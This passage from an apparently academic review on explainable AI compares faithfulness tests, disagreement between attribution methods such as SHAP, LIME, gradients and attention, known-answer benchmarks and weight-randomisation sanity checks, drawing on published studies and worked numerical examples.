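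Researchers therefore often change the input or the stated reasoning and check whether the model's answer still fits its explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, compared such tests on 11 language models and five tasks. The table gives the percentage of 100 examples that passed on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

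| Test | What the experimenter does | What counts as a pass | LLaMA 2 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | Inserts words into the input | The answer stays the same or the explanation mentions the words | 65 | 58 |
| Biasing features | Suggests an answer | The answer stays the same or the explanation mentions the suggestion | 1 | 100 |
| Adding mistakes | Puts an error into the chain of thought | The answer changes | 58 | 0 |
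| Early answering | Cuts the chain of thought short | The answer changes | 53 | 0 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the chain of thought | The answer stays the same | 47 | 100 |

Depending on the test, LLaMA 2 7B could count as almost entirely unfaithful or as mostly faithful. GPT-2 gets extreme scores on the last four tests because the changes hardly affect its answers. It passes every test that rewards an unchanged answer and fails every test that rewards a changed one, so its perfect scores don't show that its explanations are accurate.

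The scores also vary between runs. Parcalabescu and Frank repeated the tests three times for seven models on another task and found that the scores had large standard deviations because the models wrote different explanations each time. A single faithfulness score therefore needs a margin of error, just as a single SHAP ranking does.

They mainly argue that these tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. They define a faithful explanation as one that reflects the reasoning process behind the answer, but the tests examine only what the model writes. A model could produce its answers and explanations with different parameters and still keep them consistent. They therefore consider self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

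This conclusion is right about internal reasoning, but the tests can reveal more if faithfulness means accuracy about behaviour. Suppose a bank asks a language model to assess Alice's application, and the model rejects it in ten runs out of ten, each time giving low savings as the only reason. If the model still rejects her when the bank raises her savings in the prompt, but accepts her when it changes her postcode, the explanation is wrong about what the decision depends on, which ten identical explanations could not have shown. However, the edits do not show how the model uses the postcode, and an edit can also shift the model's attention to other parts of the input.

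Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure, CC-SHAP, of how closely the inputs behind a model's answer match those behind its explanation. It uses SHAP to score how much each input token contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then takes the cosine similarity of the two lists of scores. If two tokens contribute 0.8 and 0.2 to the answer but 0.2 and 0.8 to the explanation, the similarity is 0.47. On the sentence task, explanations written after the answer scored between −0.11 and 0.18 for all 11 models, so the two sets of contributions had little relation to each other.

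CC-SHAP varied much less between runs than the other tests, because the contributions stayed similar even when the wording changed. But Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that it, like the other tests, measures self-consistency. A low score does not necessarily mean that an explanation is false, since a model may need different input words to phrase a reason than to reach the answer. CC-SHAP is also subject to sampling error, because it estimates SHAP values from a small random sample of token subsets.

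Two conflicting written explanations can both be accurate, depending on when the model writes them. If the model answers and then explains its answer twice, both explanations concern the same computation. They can both be right if each names one of several real reasons, but not if each gives a different reason as the only one. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it, so two runs may reach the same answer in different ways, and each text may be accurate for its own run. Cutting short or altering the chain of thought tests whether the answer depends on it. Sampling more explanations would show how often the model gives each reason, but not whether the reason given in any one run was the real one.

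## Comparisons of different methods on the same model

Many practitioners check an explanation by running a second method on the same model. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had seen methods explain the same prediction differently. The researchers released their study in 2022 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. They measured how much the methods differ when little sampling error remains, then asked practitioners how they deal with the differences.

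### Six methods on four datasets

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on four datasets. Two were tables: the German Credit data, and records of 4,937 criminal defendants with risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that judges use to predict reoffending. The third contained news articles, which an LSTM (a network that reads a text word by word) sorted by topic. The fourth contained photographs, which the image network ResNet-18 classified.

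The researchers gave each method enough samples that adding more barely changed its explanations. Kernel SHAP covered all 128 subsets of the seven features in the COMPAS data. Most of the disagreement on these data must therefore come from the methods rather than from chance. The disagreement was often large. On a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning that the two methods tended to rank the features in opposite orders.

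The gradient methods split into two families. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different families disagreed strongly. The split appeared with every measure on the COMPAS data. It is consistent with the formulas, because only gradient × input and Integrated Gradients multiply gradients by the input's values.

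The results for text and images were more mixed. The last column gives the average that random rankings would produce, assuming a news text of 44 words.

| Data | Methods | Measure | Result | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Most pairs | Rank agreement, top 11 words | Below 0.1 | 0.02 |
| News | Gradient and gradient × input | Feature agreement, top 11 words | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| News | LIME and other methods | Rank correlation | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 |
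| News | Kernel SHAP and other methods | Rank correlation | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0 |
| Photographs, by region | LIME and Kernel SHAP | Rank correlation | 0.90 | 0 |
| Photographs, by pixel | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad | Rank correlation | 0.001 | 0 |

A rank agreement below 0.1 means that, on average, at most about one of the eleven top words has the same position in both lists. The measure is very strict, so a value this low does not necessarily mean almost complete disagreement. In two random rankings of $n$ features, any given feature has the same position with probability $1/n$, so the expected rank agreement is $1/n$ for every $k$. That is 0.14 for the seven features of the COMPAS data, 0.05 for the twenty in this version of German Credit and 0.02 for a news text. Part of the fall in rank agreement from COMPAS to German Credit therefore comes from the number of features, as Krishna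 and colleagues also suggest.

Rank agreement on the COMPAS data also fell as $k$ grew. Since the chance level does not depend on $k$, the fall suggests that the methods agree more on the order of the top features than on the order of lower-ranked ones.

The two results for photographs differ sharply, but the difference is hard to interpret because both the methods and the features changed. LIME and Kernel SHAP are closely related and scored the same regions of each photograph, which people had outlined in advance. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad come from different families and scored individual pixels. Adding up their pixel scores within the same regions would show how much of the disagreement comes from scoring pixels instead of regions.

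Methods with closely related formulas do not always agree either. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed less on the news texts than on the photographs. Each method sampled 500 of the about 18 trillion subsets of a 44-word text. More samples barely changed the scores, but the methods also weight the subsets differently, which matters more when a sample cannot cover them all.

The methods disagreed about as much on neural networks as on logistic regression, or more. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods may produce different false explanations. But methods that estimate different quantities can also agree on a simple model and disagree on a complex one, even if each is accurate. The measurements are consistent with both accounts, because nobody knows the true feature importances for these models.

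### How people choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Each person saw five pairs, each from two different methods. In 68 per cent of answers, participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. For each pair of methods, the researchers had chosen the defendant with the highest rank correlation, so these cases were comparatively favourable to agreement. Participants could also see the sign and size of every score, which can differ even when the rankings match.

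When participants saw explanations that disagreed, they said which one they would rely on or answered that it depended. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient × input in only 7.0 per cent. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched intuition. Another 23 per cent cited the common use of LIME and SHAP for tabular data.

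Using intuition to choose between explanations is risky when the model may have learned something objectionable. One participant noticed that gradient × input gave weight only to sensitive features such as age and race, and thought this might indicate bias in the data. If the network did rely on race, choosing an explanation that seemed more acceptable would hide that reliance from an auditor.

Another participant wrote that the choice depended on whether the user wanted to compare the defendant with a baseline individual or to understand the model's local behaviour. The mathematics supports this view, in which the explanations disagree because they answer different questions.

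Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements in their own work and described how they handled them. Seven used personal rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite algorithm or the one with the best documentation. Five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and two would measure fidelity. Krishna and colleagues report that 86 per cent of responses showed either arbitrary heuristics or no method, but that is only 12 people. The responses are good evidence that the problem occurs in practice, but there are too few to show reliably how common each approach is.

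### Attention weights and agreement as a verdict

Researchers have also used agreement between methods to decide whether a method counts as an explanation at all. The best-known case is attention, a mechanism that gives each position in a text a positive weight and uses these weights, which add up to 1, to average the network's internal representations. The model already computes the weights for every prediction, so researchers often display them as heatmaps meant to show which words mattered.

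In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace compared attention weights in an LSTM with two simple attribution methods, gradient × input and removing one word at a time. The rankings correlated only weakly, which they used as part of their case against treating attention weights as explanations. Neely, Schouten and colleagues call this use of correlation "agreement as evaluation" in *Order in the Court* (2021).

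Other researchers also judged attention by how well it agreed with other methods. Mohankumar and colleagues changed an LSTM so that its attention weights correlated better with Integrated Gradients, and presented the increase as evidence that attention had become more faithful. Abnar and Zuidema argued for a new way of combining attention weights by showing that the results correlated better with the effects of blanking out words.

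Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They argued that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the definition of explanation, and that attention may provide one explanation without it being the only one. They also proposed checking whether a task needs attention by giving every word the same weight and seeing whether accuracy falls.

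Neely and colleagues replaced the learned attention weights with equal weights in DistilBERT, a small transformer, and in an LSTM of the same design as Jain and Wallace's. Across five text datasets, this changed the LSTM's accuracy by less than one percentage point but lowered DistilBERT's by between 1 and 18 points. The LSTM could evidently manage these tasks without attention, so weak correlations between its attention weights and other explanations are a poor basis for rejecting attention as an explanation in networks that need it.

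Attention weights and attribution scores also differ in a more basic way. When an LSTM applies its attention weights, the representation at each position already contains information from neighbouring words. A large weight on the position of "good" in "not good" may therefore reflect both words. Transformers mix information over many layers, so Neely and colleagues used attention rollout, which combines the weights across layers into one score per token. Attention weights also cannot be negative, so they do not show whether a word counted for or against the prediction.

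The researchers compared attention with LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP. Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients, and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT. Two datasets contained single film reviews or sentences from them. The other three contained pairs of sentences or questions, and the model had to judge whether one sentence followed from the other or whether the two questions were duplicates. The table gives the Kendall coefficients averaged over the five datasets, using 500 test examples from each.

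| Comparison | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution methods with one another, leaving out the two related pairs below | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Attribution methods with attention | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Integrated Gradients with Grad-SHAP | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| DeepLIFT with Deep-SHAP | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Grad-SHAP with Deep-SHAP | 0.47 | 0.09 |

Two rankings put about 71 per cent of word pairs in the same order when their Kendall coefficient is 0.43, and about 55 per cent when it is 0.11. Random rankings would put 50 per cent in the same order. On DistilBERT, the attribution methods agreed with attention slightly more than they agreed with one another, so rejecting attention because of its low correlation would mean rejecting the attribution methods too.

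Some of the disagreement may be sampling error. Grad-SHAP is closely related to Integrated Gradients but adds random sampling, so the correlation of only 0.48 between them on DistilBERT suggests that some of the scores were noisy. LIME's scores may also have been noisy, since it used 1,000 altered copies for texts of up to 240 tokens. But noise is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement, because with the same number of copies, LIME and Integrated Gradients correlated at 0.65 for full film reviews on the LSTM and at only 0.11 on DistilBERT.

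### Objections to agreement as evaluation

In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) repeat the comparison and recommend that researchers stop evaluating attention by its correlation with other methods. They argue that no existing method has been validated as a standard. Jain and Wallace's test would be convincing if gradient × input were known to be accurate, but nobody had shown that it was. Neely and colleagues cite Hooker and colleagues, who removed the features an attribution method ranked highest, retrained the network, and found that rankings from gradient-based methods were no better than random ones.

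This objection is sound, since agreement with an inaccurate method is not evidence of accuracy.

A second argument concerns the measure, Kendall's coefficient, which gives every pair of words the same weight, including pairs in which neither word matters. In one sentence from a film review, almost all the methods highlighted the word "technically", yet the average correlation between their rankings was only 0.01. The coefficient can be low even when methods agree on the most important words. Suppose two methods agree completely on the two most important words of a 20-word sentence and put the other 18 in random order. Of the 190 pairs of words, 37 include at least one of the top two, so the expected coefficient is $37/190$, or 0.19. For a 100-word review, it is only 0.04.

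Two methods can therefore have a low correlation over a whole text and still agree about everything a reader cares about. But this does not account for all disagreement, since Krishna and colleagues also found low rank agreement when they looked only at the top eleven words. Even in the film review, Integrated Gradients did not highlight "technically", which matters to a reader who wants to know the most important word.

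Neely and colleagues also doubt that one ideal ranking exists. If it does exist, low correlation limits how accurate the methods can be. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the rankings from two methods and $R^*$ the correct one. Whenever $R_1$ and $R_2$ put two words in opposite orders, at least one of them disagrees with $R^*$. If there are no ties, it follows that

$$\tau(R_1,R^*)+\tau(R_2,R^*)\le 1+\tau(R_1,R_2)$$

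where $\tau$ is Kendall's coefficient. Two methods that correlate at 0.11 therefore have an average correlation with the correct ranking of at most 0.555. If one of them reached 0.95, the other could reach no more than 0.16.

Neely and colleagues argue that anyone who evaluates methods by their agreement must therefore conclude that at most one method is near the ideal. They find this conclusion unacceptable, so they reject the assumption that there is a single ideal. The correlations do not require this rejection, because they are equally consistent with one correct ranking that most of the methods miss.

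The stronger argument for Neely and colleagues' position is that methods can aim to measure different quantities, and requiring such methods to correlate would penalise at least one accurate method. Neely and colleagues also point out that people often cannot say which word should rank first. For example, if two words together make one sentence contradict another, neither is obviously more important. But this concerns plausibility, and people's uncertainty about a sentence does not show that the network lacks a definite response to each word.

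The argument that several different rankings can be correct is much weaker when two methods have the same target. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both aim to approximate Shapley values, but their rankings on DistilBERT had a correlation of only 0.09. If both used the same baseline, the inequality above implies that their average correlation with the exact Shapley ranking was at most 0.55, so at least one approximated it poorly. Neely and colleagues warn only against assuming that the two methods are interchangeable, which understates the problem.

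The two papers recommend different replacements for agreement. The 2021 paper recommends diagnostic tests such as those of Atanasova and colleagues, who found that gradient-based methods tended to do best but that the results depended heavily on the model and task. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, which compares measures of faithfulness on tabular data, notes that having so many measures to choose from still leaves users unsure how to proceed. Caution is also needed because, as Han and colleagues had already shown, a test can favour methods that alter the input in the same way as the test does.

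In 2022, Neely and colleagues advised practitioners to try several methods and have people judge whether the explanations match human intuition, possibly together with diagnostic tests. These judgements measure plausibility, so they cannot replace a test of faithfulness.

### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement between methods still matters to a user, even if we reject agreement as a score for methods. Suppose the bank runs two methods on Alice's application, and one ranks credit amount first while the other ranks savings first. If the bank has to give her one main reason, it can't send both. Either the methods measure different things, and the bank has to decide which one the law requires it to report, or at least one method is wrong. In both cases, the disagreement gives the bank a reason not to simply send the first result.

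The same applies to a content moderator, an example from Neely and colleagues. A model removes a post as misinformation, the post's author appeals, and the moderator wants to know which passage triggered the removal. If two methods point to different passages, the moderator can delete each passage in turn and see whether the model still flags the post. The disagreement shows where a direct test would be useful, though not which explanation is right.

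Disagreement between two methods is weaker evidence of an error when the methods disagree often. Suppose an explanation is wrong half the time, and a second method disagrees with 95 per cent of wrong explanations and 85 per cent of right ones. A disagreement raises the probability that the explanation is wrong only from 50 to about 53 per cent. If the second method disagreed with only 20 per cent of right explanations, the probability would rise to about 83 per cent. On DistilBERT, where methods disagree about nearly everything, a disagreement is weak evidence that a particular explanation is wrong. Conflicting answers for one applicant are more informative when the two methods usually agree on the model.

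*Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* cites the disagreement problem as one reason to reject post-hoc explanations in favour of models that people can read directly. That may be wise where a readable model predicts well enough, since users then don't have to choose between explainers. But disagreement alone does not show that every post-hoc explanation is false.

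### Comparisons on current language models

These experiments used classifiers that are very small by present standards, and their correlations may not hold for models that write text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes several difficulties with defining attribution for large language models, including the choice of which output to explain. Suppose the bank asks a model whether to lend to Alice, and the model writes "No, because her savings are low". One method might explain the probability of the word "No", while another might explain the probability of the whole sentence. The two would disagree even if both were perfectly accurate.

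Researchers also have to choose whether to score tokens, sentences or whole worked examples in a prompt, which may contain thousands of tokens. The results on photographs suggest that this choice could change the measured agreement considerably. Two methods might rank the sentences of Alice's application similarly but disagree about the tokens within them.

Limits on computation make it harder to distinguish real disagreement between methods from numerical error. Krishna and colleagues used 500 steps for each Integrated Gradients explanation of a news text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says such repeated calculation requires too much computation to be practical for a model with a trillion parameters. With fewer steps or samples, low agreement may partly reflect numerical error.

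Agreement between methods also has a legitimate use in checking whether a faster method can replace a slower one. Parcalabescu and Frank's CC-SHAP, which compares the inputs behind a model's answer with those behind its written explanation, is so slow that researchers applied it to only about 100 examples. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) extends the approach to tens of thousands of examples by replacing SHAP with LIME, and also tests a version of Integrated Gradients. High agreement with the SHAP scores on the same examples would justify using the faster scores instead, although it would not show that either method is faithful.

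Users cannot run the most informative comparisons on many commercial models. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that proprietary interfaces give no access to gradients or attention weights. Outside users must rely mainly on methods that alter the prompt and observe the output, such as LIME and Kernel SHAP. Agreement between these methods is weaker evidence because they are closely related.

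## Tests on models whose workings are known

A known-answer test is the most direct way to learn whether reproducible explanations are also accurate. Researchers build a model so that they know in advance which features it uses, then check whether an explainer finds them. The test's reliability depends on how accurately they know which features the model uses.

### How researchers build a known answer

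| Construction | What researchers know | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent model, such as logistic regression | The model's coefficients | The explainer may not aim to return coefficients |
| Synthetic data | The rule that produced the labels | The trained model may not follow the rule |
| Planted feature in real data | Which feature predicts the label | The model may use something else that also predicts it |
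| Network with weights set by hand | Every step of the computation | The network may be unlike any trained one |

With synthetic data, researchers know how the labels were generated, but an explanation has to describe the model. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the labels depend only on features A and B, which correlate with C and D. A model could predict the labels well from C and D. A faithful explanation would then name C and D, but it would fail a test based on how the labels were generated.

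A model can reach perfect accuracy without using every feature designed into its training data. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a network trained on images with designed objects in the centre and at the edge, which reached 100 per cent accuracy on those images using only the objects at the edge. *AttributionLab* therefore designs the network as well as the data, but warns that testing only on designed networks might bias the results.

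Agarwal and colleagues built a generator of synthetic data in which the features are independent and the points form well-separated clusters, each with its own labelling rule. They prove that the most accurate possible model must use the features in each cluster's rule. The proof does not cover less accurate models, so it may not apply to their neural network, which labelled 90 per cent of the test points correctly.

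A model must also recognise which cluster a point belongs to, which the rules leave out. The first cluster lies far out along the first feature, the second along the second, and so on. A model may therefore need the first feature to identify the first cluster, even if that cluster's rule gives the feature no weight. SHAP can compare a point with others far away, so it could credit the feature correctly and still score lower.

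Planted features raise the same difficulty in real data. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built pairs of models and inputs in which the relative importance of features should be known, and found that some methods were more likely than others to credit unimportant features. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that the benchmark's expected answers can be wrong. It assumes that a model will use a foreground object that matches the label, but the model could rely on the background alone. (This is not the Zhou of *S-LIME*.)

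They also checked an earlier set of dog and bird pictures in which the background always matched the animal. A network could reach high accuracy using the animal, the background or both, so its accuracy does not show which it uses.

### Planted features that a model must use

Zhou and colleagues solve this problem by making the original features useless. They keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, so a model that uses only the original picture has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r,1-r)$, which is no better than guessing when $r=0.5$. They then alter each picture according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark to every picture labelled positive. A model that does much better than chance must be using the alteration. With 200 test pictures, a model that guessed would have less than a one in $10^{40}$ chance of reaching 95 per cent accuracy.

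The correct region has to include places where a watermark could have been, because the absence of a watermark is also evidence. Zhou and colleagues note that earlier tests often ignored this and could therefore reject correct explanations.

In one test, researchers trained 100 image networks, each to distinguish two similar bird species with the help of one of five alterations: blur, brightness, hue, pixel noise or a watermark. In the 70 per cent of runs that passed 95 per cent accuracy, a good saliency map should place nearly all of its total absolute score in the altered region. None of the five saliency methods did so consistently. SHAP did best, placing 69 per cent of the score in regions that covered 40 per cent of the image on average, where random scores would place 40 per cent. It scored pixels inside the region roughly three times as high as pixels outside it.

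The measure tends to give small regions low percentages, because tiny scores add up over a large background. If a watermark covers 5 per cent of the image and its pixels score ten times as high as the rest, it receives only 34 per cent of the total, although anyone looking at the map would see it. A low percentage therefore doesn't always mean the map would mislead a person.

But the other results are also discouraging:

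- The methods' success depended strongly on the type of alteration.
- Maps often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.
- SHAP found conspicuous watermarks more easily than faint ones, although people need the most help with the faint ones.
- As a network became more accurate during training, it must have relied more on the alteration, but only SHAP with watermarks showed a consistent increase.

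Zhou and colleagues also varied $r$, so that the original picture carried some information. For a nearly perfect classifier, accuracy is 0.5 with no features and 1 with the altered region, whether or not the rest of the picture is available. With only the rest, accuracy is some $a\le r$. Averaging over the two orders in which the parts can be added gives the region a Shapley value of $\tfrac12[(1-0.5)+(1-a)]$ and the rest $\tfrac12(a-0.5)$. The region's share of the total is $1.5-a$, which is at least $1.5-r$, or 70 per cent when $r=0.8$.

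Many of the maps fell outside this range, including SHAP's maps for alterations other than watermarks. This is weaker evidence against SHAP than it looks, because the calculation divides up accuracy over a whole dataset, while SHAP divides up the output for one image.

Zhou and colleagues applied the same procedure to text. They gave random labels to 12,000 beer reviews, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. An LSTM with attention reached over 97 per cent accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. Yet the articles, which made up 7.9 per cent of the words, received only 8.6 per cent of the attention.

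In another version, only the articles in the first half of each review matched the label. The first network focused its attention on those articles, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers retrained the network ten more times. Over all 11 runs, the articles received an average of 15.9 per cent of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. Every network had to use those articles, so different but equally good ways of solving the task cannot explain the variation. Neighbouring words may have carried the information, as is usual in an LSTM, but the weights would still mislead a reader who took them as scores for words.

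Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method before using it on a real model, by training a similar model that must use a known feature and checking whether the method finds that feature. A bank, for example, could plant a feature in copies of its loan data. If the method missed the planted feature, the bank would have a good reason to reject the method, but finding it would be less conclusive because the bank's real model may use features that are harder to detect.

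### Stability and accuracy on a benchmark

A benchmark with known coefficients makes it possible to compare accuracy with stability across methods. Agarwal and colleagues trained a logistic regression on HELOC, a dataset of 9,871 applications for home equity credit with 23 features, and explained its predictions for 1,000 test applicants. They measured accuracy as the Spearman correlation between each method's ranking and the ranking by the model's coefficients. Their measure of instability is

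$$\mathrm{RIS}=\max_{x'}\frac{\|e_x-e_{x'}\|\,/\,\|e_x\|}{\|x-x'\|\,/\,\|x\|}$$

where $e_x$ is the explanation of input $x$, and $x'$ is an almost identical input with the same predicted class. RIS (relative input stability) is therefore the largest relative change in the explanation per relative change in the input. The published values are logarithms, and a lower value means a more stable method.

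| Method | Correlation with the coefficients | Instability (log RIS) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, without multiplying by the input | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Plain gradient | 1.00 | 2.75 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| LIME | 0.95 | 9.86 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 2.75 |
| SHAP | 0.29 | 9.68 |

Gradient × input is exactly as stable as the plain gradient, but its ranking of the features is very different from the ranking given by the coefficients. SmoothGrad ranks every feature correctly even though it is the least stable method.

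SmoothGrad can rank the features of a logistic regression correctly because the model's gradient at any input is a positive multiple of its coefficients. Each noisy copy of the input therefore gives the same correct ranking. Only the overall size of the scores varies, so comparing rankings alone would show no instability.

The three methods that use random sampling have values near 10, and the other three have values below 3. The inputs change by only about $10^{-5}$, so even slight sampling noise looks large by comparison. The measure therefore probably reflects run-to-run variation as well as sensitivity to the input, which makes it more relevant to reproducibility than its name suggests.

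Few studies report how strongly reproducibility correlates with measured accuracy. In Telnoff and colleagues' results for scanned pages, the direction of the relationship depended on the measure of correctness. In Watson and colleagues' results, the less consistent explanations did slightly better. Agarwal and colleagues do not report a correlation coefficient, but one can be calculated from their averages for the six methods. A positive value in the next table means that the more stable methods ranked the features more accurately.

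| Dataset | Spearman correlation between stability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| HELOC | 0.08 |
| Adult Income | 0.21 |
| Synthetic data | 0.33 |
| German Credit | 0.70 |
| Framingham Heart Study | 0.70 |

All five values are positive, but with only six methods a coefficient would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The values also come from the same methods applied to different datasets, so they are not independent. At most, they suggest a weak tendency for stable methods to be more accurate.

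Even this depends on treating the coefficients, which are slopes, as the correct answer for methods that measure contributions. Contributions also depend on the features' values, which is why gradient × input had a correlation of 0.90 with the coefficients on the synthetic data but −0.01 on the Give Me Some Credit dataset.

A single setting can have the same effect. Agarwal and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients without its final step, which multiplies the average gradient by the distance from the baseline. With that step and a baseline of zero, the method would give the same ranking as gradient × input here, and its correlation would fall from 1.00 to 0.29.

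The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and this version of Integrated Gradients agree perfectly because of their formulas, as do the other algebraically equivalent methods for linear models.

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed the randomisation test that XRAI failed. Researchers can run it without knowing which features a network uses. They randomised the weights of image networks progressively from the output back to the input in one experiment, and one layer at a time in another. In both, they compared each new saliency map with the original.

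The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, which computes gradients but sets negative ones to zero at each ReLU, hardly changed on any network or dataset, even after every layer was randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation output by a Grad-CAM map, hardly changed either. Both guided methods would have passed a test of run-to-run reproducibility. Their maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

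In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks reached over 95 per cent accuracy on the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. The Guided Backpropagation map of a handwritten zero still gave positive scores to most of the digit. An analyst could easily have thought it came from a network that had learned to recognise digits.

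After randomisation, the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient × input still showed the outline of the object, and the correlation between absolute scores stayed high. But the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers.

Two gradient × input maps can have strongly correlated absolute scores even when their signed scores are uncorrelated. Suppose that 80 per cent of an image's pixels are zero, as in a picture of a digit on a blank background. Gradient × input gives these pixels a score of zero whatever the network does. Suppose also that the other pixels' scores are unrelated in the two maps, and equally often positive and negative. The Spearman correlation is then 0 between the signed scores but 0.98 between the absolute scores, because both maps rank the blank pixels last. A bank that compared two explanations only by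 the absolute size of their scores could likewise overestimate their agreement if most of an applicant's features were zero.

### Why several methods ignore the later layers

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested methods that pass a relevance score back through the network by their own rules instead of using the gradient. Like Guided Backpropagation, all of them except DeepLIFT gave explanations that did not depend on the later layers. The methods that failed included Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation and a version of LRP that passes back only positive contributions.

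The reason lies in how these three methods combine the layers. At each layer $l$, they multiply the relevance coming from the layer above by a matrix $Z_l$ with no negative entries:

$$r_l=Z_l\,r_{l+1}$$

The relevance of the input is therefore the product of all the matrices, applied to a starting vector that selects the class. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which has the form $c\gamma^{\top}$. Multiplying any vector $v$ by it gives

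$$c\,\gamma^{\top}v=(\gamma^{\top}v)\,c$$

This always points in the direction $c$. Once the product of the layers near the input has this form, later layers can change only the factor $\gamma^{\top}v$, and rescaling the map for display removes that factor.

Suppose, for example, that every layer has two units and the matrix

$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

Relevance that starts entirely at the first unit becomes $(0.7, 0.3)$ after one layer, and relevance that starts entirely at the second becomes $(0.4, 0.6)$. Each further layer shrinks the difference between the two vectors to 30 per cent of its previous size. After five layers they are $(0.572, 0.428)$ and $(0.570, 0.430)$, so the map is nearly the same whichever unit it was meant to explain.

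The same effect occurs in real networks. Sixt and colleagues applied the positive-only version of LRP to a photograph of a cat and a dog. The maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. The final layer determines which class the network predicts, so a method whose maps don't depend on that layer cannot explain the prediction.

The gradient avoids the problem because its matrices contain negative entries. The $\epsilon$ version of LRP, which is equivalent to gradient × input on most ReLU networks, also avoids it. DeepLIFT keeps positive and negative relevance but lets each influence the other, and when Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT also failed. Guided Backpropagation fails for a different reason, related to how it sets negative gradients to zero.

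Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation and positive-only LRP use the same rule under different names, and none of them has a random step. They would therefore give reproducible maps that resemble one another, but they would all share the error of failing to distinguish the cat from the dog.

### Objections to the randomisation test

Whether a method passes depends partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) placed several objects in each image and trained networks on different tasks, such as naming the shape or the digit, so the correct map was different for each network. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object, and both gave visibly different maps for a network with random weights. According to the study, the test gives no reason to prefer one method over the other.

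This can be reconciled with Sixt and colleagues' result. Networks trained for different tasks differ in their early layers too, and Guided Backpropagation may show which object those layers respond to, but it would not show how the last layer uses that information. The original test probably made Guided Backpropagation look worse than it is at locating objects, but the method is still unsuitable for explaining why a network chose one class over another.

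*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) notes that the way researchers randomise the weights also matters. In that study, too, DeepLIFT and the other methods that leave the gradient unmodified responded to randomisation.

The randomisation test can expose an explanation method that ignores the model, but passing it does not show that the method describes the model correctly. Researchers sometimes treat a pass as proof. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new image classifier, found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and took this as evidence that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". An explainer that used the weights only as a seed for random scores would also pass.

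### Every combination of stability and accuracy

The table gives one documented case of each combination.

| | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | Plain gradient on HELOC: little change between nearly identical applicants, and the same ranking as the coefficients | Positive-only LRP on photographs: no random step, but almost the same map for "cat" and "dog" |
| **Unstable** | Exact SHAP values for retrained tree models: rankings change because the models do | Attention on beer reviews: large differences between 11 trained networks, and often little weight on the words they had to use |

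The cases involve different kinds of stability, so they do not show how common each combination of stability and accuracy is. The HELOC results alone could illustrate all four combinations. In those results, LIME is unstable but accurate, gradient × input is stable but inaccurate, and SHAP is neither stable nor accurate. But gradient × input and SHAP are inaccurate only if the user wants slopes, whereas a map that hardly distinguishes a cat from a dog is wrong under any interpretation. SHAP with K-Means backgrounds is also stable but can be inaccurate.

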